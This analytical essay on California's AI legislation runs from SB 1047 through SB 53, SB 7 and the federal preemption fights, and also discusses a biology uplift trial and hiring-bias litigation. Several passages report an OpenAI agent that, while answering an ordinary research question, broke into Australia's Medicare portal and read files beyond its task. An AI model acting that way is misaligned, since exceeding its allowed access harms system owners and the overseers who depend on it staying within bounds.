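The biological evidence is much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory, using a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet. The other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

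The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong reagents.

Both groups had internet access, so the trial measured how much a model added to information that people could find elsewhere, which was also what mattered under SB 1047.

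The trial does not rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and got further through almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

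Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2024 that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the physical work, and the results partly support this. But they had named growing cultures as one of the obstacles, and AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The trial did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not give many novices the abilities of a virologist in 2025, but it does not show what the models of late 2026 could do for a more skilled user.

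### Whether any of this was a critical harm

None of these events comes close to meeting SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Zero Energy had no victims, and the laboratory trial produced no weapon. The Medicare breach involved a real target and a model acting with little supervision, but it caused no deaths and far less than $500 million in damage. The portal was also not "critical infrastructure" under the bill, which limits the term to systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

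No publicly documented event appears to have met the bill's definition of critical harm by early December 2026, so in that sense the harms are still hypothetical more than two years after the veto. A covered model would have to cause or materially enable the harm, so a very expensive hack would not qualify just because the hackers had used AI at some point.

The Medicare breach might have met the bill's lower standard for an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which included a covered model autonomously doing something a user had not requested, if that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that reading files on a statistics server did not increase that risk. The attorney general could have answered that an agent that breaks into a government server to finish a research task might do the same to a more important server. It is also not publicly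 known whether the model cost enough to train for the bill to cover it.

If the breach counted, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it to California's attorney general. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, and the company told Australia on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox for security tips. Australia might not have learned of the breach any sooner through a California report, but a regulator would have known about four weeks earlier.

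The bill would have required developers to assess a model before release, whether or not a critical harm had ever happened. They would have had to consider results like those from Zero Energy, along with the model's safeguards. The capability for cyberattacks is no longer "theoretical," though the harm still is. There is still little public evidence of a dangerous capability in biology.

### Mobley v. Workday

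Critics contrasted these uncertain dangers with discrimination, which they regarded as already demonstrated. Present harms can also be hard to prove, as the best-known American lawsuit on the subject shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

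In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. The company denies that its software discriminates, and the 2025 ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether it does.

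Mobley's rejections were real, but he still had to prove that the software caused them and that it did so unlawfully. In one of the clearer cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000. Nobody can point to an equivalent case involving an AI-built pathogen.

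That difference does not show that the pathogen is impossible, just as Zero Energy does not show that hiring software is fair. Courts and researchers can look for bias in records of past decisions, but a rare disaster leaves no records until it happens, and a few years without one are weak evidence that it will not. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were as high as 10 percent a year, there would still be an 81 percent chance of getting through two years without one.

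A larger disaster does not automatically matter more. A 1 percent yearly chance of $500 million in damage, the bill's minimum, has an expected cost of $5 million a year. If even one in a thousand of the 1.1 billion rejections was unlawful, those 1.1 million rejections could easily cost applicants more in total. A pathogen that killed a million people would reverse the comparison even if it were much less likely. The case for putting catastrophe first therefore depends on disasters far above the bill's minimum, for which the public evidence is weakest.

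## Whether attention to catastrophe displaced action on present harms

A person could agree that catastrophic risks deserve a law and still object to SB 1047 if the campaign for it left less effort for laws on hiring or housing. People who made the distraction argument rarely specified who was distracted. The public might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction, journalists might write about it less, or legislators might pass fewer laws on it. Researchers could test the first possibility with an experiment, the second by comparing newspaper coverage before and after catastrophe became a popular subject, and the third with evidence about why particular bills passed or failed.

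### Public concern

In the first half of 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through California's legislature, two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them uniform.

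Participants then rated various outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. If catastrophe distracts the public, people who had just read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences:

| Study | Participants | Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of present harms |
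|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2024) | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (five-point scale) |
| 2 (May 2024) | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 (ten-point scales) |
| 3 (June 2024) | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (five-point) and +0.14 (ten-point), likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 (ten-point) |

Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the increase in the first study was clearly significant. In both studies that used the five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Participants had evidently taken in what they read, but most of the results suggest that it made them no less concerned about present harms. In the third study, they rated immediate risks well above existential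 ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction. The fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger. Judging from the published figures, the third study's margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as big as the earlier one is unlikely among the people sampled. But the third study was not an exact repeat of the second. It had no British participants, and its participants rated every outcome, while those in the second study rated one from each category. No other team appears to have tried an exact repeat.

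The article's title is stronger than these results justify. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

A survey experiment also cannot show what happens among legislators or funders. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two groups, and legislators' time is limited too. Committee chairs and grantmakers also hear about AI from lobbyists, donors and colleagues for months, whereas participants read five headlines once.

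*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against the claim that attention to catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also mentions Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

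Some evidence suggests that catastrophe draws little public attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organizations, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilization. Concern rose when campaigners talked about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If that is right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

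### Press coverage and funding

Displacement is more plausible in newspapers than in survey answers because editors have limited space. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to classify the harms mentioned in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. That period includes the pause letter and the veto.

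Existential risks came up in 7.2 percent of the articles, discrimination and bias in 13 percent, and privacy in 13.6 percent. Half mentioned a societal risk, a broad category that includes job losses and election deception. Some of the disasters in SB 1047 fell outside the existential category, because the researchers put advice on building biological weapons under "content safety", along with abusive messages and sexual images. Even if every content-safety story had been about weapons, the two categories together would have covered less than a sixth of the articles.

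The figures are approximate. In a check of about a thousand summaries, the model put roughly one in seven into a clearly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified. The rest were often behind paywalls, so the sample underrepresents publications that many policymakers read.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up on six countries, found that 20.2 percent of the American articles covered discrimination and toxic content and 20 percent covered AI safety and system failures. The follow-up is harder to interpret because the second category mixes very different stories. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about machines that might annihilate humanity.

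Both studies show that catastrophe did not dominate the news, but neither tested whether it displaced anything. A story about extinction might replace one about face recognition, or it might persuade an editor to hire an AI reporter who then covers both. A test would need to check whether coverage of discrimination fell when extinction became news in the spring of 2023, but the success of ChatGPT would make the comparison difficult because it drew attention to AI of every kind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT brought in the investment and that fears of extinction followed.

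No one seems to have systematically studied funding for work on AI's present harms, but the grants that are public do not suggest that it collapsed. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, less than three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on AI's present effects. Without the talk of extinction, they might have pledged more, or less because AI would have seemed less urgent.

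### What California passed in 2024

If SB 1047 crowded out other bills, it most likely did so in Sacramento in 2024. CalMatters (2024) reported that the bill received more attention than any other AI measure that year, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it drew far more attention from policy specialists than AB 2930, the bill on automated decisions.

But Newsom signed many other AI bills that September. The Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 and then lists 18:

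| Subject | Bills signed |
|---|---|
| Digital replicas of performers | AB 2602, AB 1836 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 |
| Deceptive election content | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 |
| Disclosure of AI-made content and training data | SB 942, AB 2013 |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 |
| Privacy | AB 1008 |
| Government use and infrastructure | SB 896 |
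| Definitions and education | AB 2885, AB 2876, SB 1288 |

Some of these laws gave people specific new protections. AB 2602 makes a contract clause that lets a studio use a digital copy of a performer unenforceable if the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. When health plans use AI to review treatment requests, SB 1120 requires them to base the result on the patient's own clinical circumstances and forbids them from letting the software replace a clinician's decision.

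SAG-AFTRA had called two replica bills, AB 2602 and AB 1836 (which covers dead performers), a legislative priority. The legislature passed both before the union endorsed SB 1047 in the same session, so the endorsement probably took little away from them. Fortune (2024) described Hollywood's support for SB 1047 as building on the union's success with the two bills, so in this case a campaign about a present harm seems to have helped one about catastrophe.

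The number 18 makes the session look more productive than it was. Three of the bills only define AI or deal with education, and SB 896 is partly about catastrophe, since it orders a study of threats to infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. EFF (2024) argued that two of the election bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839, probably violate the First Amendment, and reported that a federal judge had suspended enforcement of AB 2839 within a month of its signing. Half of the 18 deal with synthetic images or voices, and none is a general law against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature could clearly act on present harms while it debated SB 1047, but it did so mostly where the victim was obvious and few businesses had to change how they make decisions.

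AB 2930 would have required much more of businesses, and the Senate shelved it about 15 minutes before the session ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

Alex Hanna, the head of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender had criticized talk of extinction in 2023. Hanna told CalMatters that SB 1047 showed lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on preventing specific kinds of discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on face recognition in criminal investigations. This may be a fair criticism of the legislature's priorities, but Hanna did not say that AB 2930 failed because of SB 1047.

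Reporters and lawyers gave more ordinary reasons for the failure of AB 2930, an AI discrimination bill. CalMatters wrote that the Senate Appropriations Committee had narrowed the bill to employment, a subject on which state agencies were already drafting rules, and that its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then withdrew it. Nearly 100 companies had opposed it, including Pfizer, Blue Shield and the dating company Bumble. JD Supra's *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature* attributed the failure to lawmakers' inability to agree on a final version. Any of this could have happened without SB 1047.

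The history of Bauer-Kahan's bill before and after 2024 is also evidence against displacement. Her first attempt to pass a law on automated decisions failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. CalMatters (2025) reported that in September 2025 she postponed her third attempt, AB 1018, to allow for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. The 2025 delay is weaker evidence, because Wiener had another bill on frontier models that year.

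Colorado is one case that could support the displacement theory, since it passed its discrimination law in the spring of 2024 with no competing bill on catastrophic risk. But opponents there had four weeks to organize, while California's had many months.

Another explanation may be that ambitious bills did badly in 2024, whether they dealt with catastrophe or with present harms. A third California bill, AB 3211, would have required labels on AI-generated content. Gerard de Graaf, who ran the European Union's office in San Francisco, had advised the legislators behind SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211. He told CalMatters that the three bills together would accomplish most of what the EU's AI Act sets out to do. All three failed. Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Irvine, blamed the political power of technology companies for the loss of AB 2930, the discrimination bill. That does not fully explain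 the failure of AB 3211, which Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported.

Less publicized AI bills fared better than SB 1047. In National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* (2024), lawyers predicted that these bills would have more lasting impact than the more widely publicized SB 1047. SB 1047 may have helped some of them by keeping lobbyists busy, though there is no direct evidence for that. The list of signed bills also doesn't show whether attention to catastrophe kept other bills from reaching a committee. If a legislator decided not to write a bill on tenant screening because the debate was focused on bioweapons, there would probably be no public record of that decision.

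### Newsom's veto message

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and he cited the bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks" as examples of a better method. He did not argue that attention to catastrophe had displaced action on present harms.

Governor Newsom's two main criticisms of SB 1047 were that it was too narrow and that it was too broad. He said it was too narrow because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and the public would have a false sense of security. Someone who feared catastrophe could agree with that and ask for a stricter law. He said it was too broad because it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting.

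The second criticism is close to what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued about regulating uses, and the law firm Covington & Burling compared it to the approach in Colorado's act. It is a good reason to have a law like Colorado's but a weaker criticism of SB 1047, because the bill placed its duties on the company that developed a model, not on a shop that used the model to answer customers. A rule limited to high-risk settings, such as hospitals and banks, would also miss much of what worried the bill's supporters, including a criminal asking a general-purpose chatbot about pathogens. Similarly, OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal after the company's researchers gave it an ordinary question about public spending.

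Newsom agreed with the ethics critics less than this passage suggests. He listed deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and disruption at work among the current risks, but never mentioned discrimination, Hanna's main concern. He also accepted much of Wiener's case, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Zoe Lofgren disagreed with him on both points.

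AB 2930 never reached Newsom, so it is hard to know whether he would have signed a strong law on critical decisions. In his announcement on the day of the veto, he gave discrimination no special priority. He asked Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and two other experts to help develop safeguards based on an analysis of frontier models and their risks. He told the state's emergency office to extend its study of AI threats from energy to water and then communications. He also promised talks with unions and companies about AI in the workplace. If concern about catastrophe was taking up too much of the state's expertise, the veto did little to change that.

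### Reactions to the veto

The bill's supporters mostly blamed the technology industry for the veto. Neither Senator Scott Wiener nor the bill's three sponsors blamed AI ethics advocates in the statements his office released. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" and complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

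Teri Olle said the bill's failure showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), her group, Economic Security California Action, also regretted the lost chance to widen access to the technology, which it had argued for since the spring. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, likewise attributed the opposition to companies that wanted to be "accountable to no one". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned that young people would inherit whatever damage AI caused, a generational argument that had been missing from the committee papers.

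Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Newsom had identified the right question but answered it wrongly. He thought the state could either require companies to develop the most capable models safely or let them develop those models unsafely and then try to restrict how people used them.

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticizing generative AI, told KQED's *California Blinks* that amendments had left the bill mainly symbolic. He still thought the veto would teach Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos" without having to fix it. Lofgren told KQED that any framework should rest on empirical data and come from Congress. In the statement KQED quoted, she did not mention the discrimination and deepfakes she had raised in August.

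In its review of the session, EFF counted the defeat of SB 1047 among its four victories and said it had opposed the bill, though its official position in July had been "support if amended". It repeated the point about distraction from its March letter and asked legislators to regulate real-world harms instead. EFF also reported that Newsom had also vetoed AB 3048, a privacy bill it supported that would have required browsers to let people opt out of having their data sold or shared. Newsom's reason was that developers should address the design questions before regulators did.

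## Whether the two camps can work together

By the end of 2024, California had neither a law on frontier models nor a general law on AI and discrimination, and several trade associations had opposed the bills for both. AI ethics advocates and AI safety organizations therefore had an obvious reason to work together.

The case for an alliance is that the two camps make some very similar demands. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) wanted employers in Colorado to tell applicants about hiring software, and SB 1047's sponsors wanted developers to publish their safety plans. In both cases, a company knew things about its system that the people at risk did not. Both camps also want to protect employees who report problems and to make companies liable for the harm they cause. An alliance could also draw on unions' members and influence with legislators, and on AI safety organizations' technical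 knowledge, which few unions can match.

The argument against working together is that these demands may only sound alike. A law that protects an engineer who reports a bioweapons risk may do nothing for one who reports a biased lending model. AI safety organizations also depend largely on donors who want to prevent catastrophes, and the organizations may lose interest in their allies' bills once their own has passed. The worst outcome for rights groups would be a bargain in which Congress adopts rules on catastrophic risk and, in exchange, overrides the states' other AI laws (preemption). Unions and civil-rights groups, whose popularity had helped the campaign, would then lose their own protections.

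### Who supported SB 53

Wiener's next bill on frontier models, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Zoe Lofgren had liked (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 53 (Wiener)*). In July 2025, Wiener added disclosure rules based on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto (Encode AI, 2025). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the three people who led that work. Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

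Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill, as they had the old one. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which does not appear among the supporters at all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 54 supporting organizations, counting three entries for Encode as one. That is only slightly more than SB 1047 had in July 2024, but the mix had changed:

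| Group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SEIU California | Support | Support |
| Iron Workers | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Support |
| TechEquity | Support | Support |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Support |
| Young People's Alliance | Not listed | Support |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
| EFF | Support if amended | Not listed |
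| Latino Community Foundation | Support | Not listed |
| Consumer Watchdog | Support | Not listed |
| SAG-AFTRA and NOW | Letters to the governor | Not listed |
| ACLU California Action and NAACP | Not listed | Not listed |

The most important newcomer was the California Federation of Labor Unions, the state branch of the AFL-CIO. Encode had been the only youth group on the 2024 register, and at least four others now joined it. Several groups of parents and children's advocates also joined, including Mothers Against Media Addiction. SB 53 contains nothing specifically about children, but Encode and Common Sense Media had run a campaign together that spring, which may have helped attract these groups.

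The Latino Community Foundation's absence from the 2025 register is a real loss of support, because it had backed SB 1047 at the same stage. The absence of SAG-AFTRA and NOW means less, because the register predates the bill's final votes and both groups had endorsed SB 1047 only after its final votes. The major civil-rights organizations again took no position.

A letter of August 7, 2025, available as Encode AI's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), is better evidence of cooperation. No union had signed the joint letter for SB 1047, but the state labor federation and the Iron Workers signed this one alongside Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. However, the signers made only the safety camp's arguments, about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and never mentioned jobs or discrimination.

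### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Part of the reason SB 53 passed is that it asked for much less than SB 1047:

| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No |
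| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planning, if funded | Planning, if funded |

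Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a plan explaining how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does not set a standard that their precautions must meet, but a company that breaks its own plan can be fined.

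Several of the cuts came after the unions signed the August letter. Amendments on September 5 removed the requirement for outside audits from 2030, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and lowered the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. Oakland Privacy's support looks odd, because SB 53 ended up with neither the outside checks nor the right to sue that the group had requested in 2024. The group may not have updated its position, since the committee's staff warned that some groups had not had time to do so.

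SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. OpenAI might have had to report its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal if SB 1047 were law, but it probably would not have to under SB 53, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if no one is injured, but nothing public suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI.

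In return, only nine organizations opposed SB 53 in September 2025, four of them unless it was amended, whereas about 170 had opposed SB 1047 by July 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. CalChamber had called the danger hypothetical in 2024, but in 2025 it and two other associations complained that SB 53 neglected the "very real risks" of dangerous models from small companies. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size".

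SB 53 has limited benefits for rights groups. Like SB 1047, it does not protect employees who report discrimination, and it does not require companies to publish anything about bias. The law does reserve three of the 14 seats on the CalCompute consortium for labor and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups, but the consortium only plans a computing cluster that the state may never build.

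### SB 7 and whether the support ran both ways

The legislature passed SB 7, a bill to regulate software that manages workers, in the same week as SB 53. Senator Jerry McNerney authored SB 7, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, which had just supported SB 53, sponsored it. AI safety organizations therefore had an easy opportunity to support the federation in return.

Supporters called SB 7 the No Robot Bosses Act. In an October 3 letter, available as EFF's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), they told Newsom about Amazon delivery drivers who said they had lost their work because of traffic jams or locked apartment buildings. They also cited a survey in which 20 percent of managers let software make final decisions about workers with no human oversight. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. Employers who relied primarily on software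 would have needed a person to review its output and any other relevant evidence. They would also have had to tell workers which kinds of decisions the software affected.

The legislature weakened this bill too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that let workers appeal a dismissal, correct errors in their data and sue. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), later amendments removed all three rights and replaced a $500 penalty for each violation with a flat $500 penalty.

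The final register lists 55 supporters, including CDT, TechEquity and dozens of unions, but no AI safety organizations and none of SB 53's three sponsors. The October letter, which Data & Society, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also signed, has no AI safety organizations among its signatories either.

A comparison with the register in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) shows that only five organizations backed both bills: the labor federation, SEIU California, TechEquity, the California Democratic Party and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization. Six business groups, including CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed both bills in some form.

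Limited time is a weaker excuse here than in Colorado. SB 7 was before the legislature from spring until September, and the safety organizations were lobbying in the same building with help from the bill's sponsor. The labor federation may never have asked them, or they may have thought a bill about scheduling and dismissals was outside their expertise. Neither reason suggests hostility, but either would mean that the alliance in Sacramento covered only one camp's bill.

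Encode's absence is the most surprising, because it had called for a "both/and" approach in 2024. Economic Security California Action had at least supported AB 2930, the discrimination bill, the year before. Legislators reciprocated more, since Wiener voted for McNerney's SB 7 and McNerney had voted for Wiener's SB 53.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October, within weeks of signing SB 53. He had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring where people used AI. SB 7 covered only one setting, the workplace, but he objected that its "unfocused notification requirements" would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also wanted to see how well upcoming privacy regulations worked before adding a new law.

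There is no sign that SB 53 reduced support for SB 7, although a skeptic could say that rights groups should have expected to help pass a safety law and get nothing for workers. SB 7 had nearly 70 opponents, from hospitals and grocers to county governments, because it would have affected almost every large employer in the state. SB 53 placed its main duties on a handful of companies, several of which already published similar documents. A few more letters from AI safety organizations would probably not have changed Newsom's mind about SB 7.

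### The 2025 campaign against a federal moratorium

The two camps cooperated more closely in Washington, where they faced a common threat. In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. It would have suspended Colorado's act and any law on frontier models that California later passed.

On May 19, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress and 140 other signatories asked Congress to reject the moratorium. NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists them all. They included Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, as well as Data & Society, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, NOW and SEIU. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that works on AI safety, also signed, but the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety did not.

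The signers warned that without state laws, abuses could range from unfair rents and civil-rights violations to "the production of biological weapons". In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors had accused the Future of Life Institute of fearmongering. Two years later, her institute signed the letter, which briefly mentioned AI-enabled weapons but was mostly about discrimination, sexual deepfakes, chatbots' conversations with children and biased decisions in health care. The safety groups joined a campaign that rights groups had largely framed, whereas for SB 53 the unions had signed on to the safety groups' arguments.

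Two days later, Encode helped lead a separate appeal by 77 organizations, which Common Sense Media (2025) published. It focused on dangers to children, including sexualized AI companions. Encode's Adam Billen argued that technology companies wanted to take power away from the states because they knew they could stall laws in Congress.

Civil-rights organizations also ran their own campaign. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* was signed by the ACLU, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, none of which had signed the May 19 letter. No AI safety organizations signed it. The signers made a more specific case than Demand Progress had, pointing out that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by face-recognition systems were Black, and that the moratorium could weaken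 ordinary civil-rights laws as well as laws about AI.

Demand Progress and the Leadership Conference signed each other's letters, so the two letters were not signs of a feud. Economic Security Project Action, whose California affiliate sponsored both of Wiener's bills, signed both letters. Its sister organization Economic Security California joined the Lawyers' Committee and EPIC in a statement published by the AI Now Institute. The Economic Security groups did more than any other network to connect the two camps, probably because their interest in corporate power gives them something in common with each.

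On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Nearly every Republican voted for removal, and pressure from within their party probably mattered more than pressure from progressive groups. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 130 of the 260 state legislators who wrote to the Senate opposing the moratorium were Republicans.

The campaign also required very little agreement. Groups that wanted to save Colorado's act and groups that wanted a law on frontier models could both oppose a ban on enforcing any state law without endorsing each other's bills. The same method worked again that autumn, when members of Congress considered adding a ban to a defense bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) reported that more than 250 organizations objected, including SAG-AFTRA and Mozilla. The signers repeated the sentence about biological weapons.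 Congress again declined to pass a ban.

### The executive order and the preemption fights of 2026

In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to act.

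The two camps then began to produce joint documents about what they wanted as well as what they opposed. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of 33 principles, including labels for bots and criminal liability for executives in some cases. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, named the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and Public Citizen among its supporters. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, endorsed it individually.

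Others were the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Such breadth helps win votes in Congress, but it could make the coalition awkward for civil-rights groups. People who agree that humans should control AI may disagree about whether an employer should be liable when its software rejects more Black applicants than white ones. None of the declaration's five themes is explicitly about discrimination. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, far more than most rights groups could afford, so it would strongly influence which shared concerns the public heard about.

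The best evidence that safety organizations could also support labor came that spring. Forty organizations asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation, in a letter published as the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Their concerns were discrimination, workplace surveillance, privacy and economic security. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed it alongside the AFL-CIO, the Leadership Conference and Data & Society. The Future of Life Institute added its name by May 7, after the others had delivered the letter. None of these three safety organizations needed the letter for its own work on catastrophic risk. But the letter endorsed no particular bill, so signing it was a smaller commitment than lobbying for SB 7 would have been.

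A more difficult test came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

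On that wording, the safety camp had as much to lose as anyone, even though the draft looked like the bargain that skeptics had warned about. SB 53 is plainly about developing models, whereas parts of a law like Colorado's might have survived because it is mostly about using them. Unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft within two days. A safety group did too, saying that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their objections differed, but neither side was eager to accept the draft at the other's expense.

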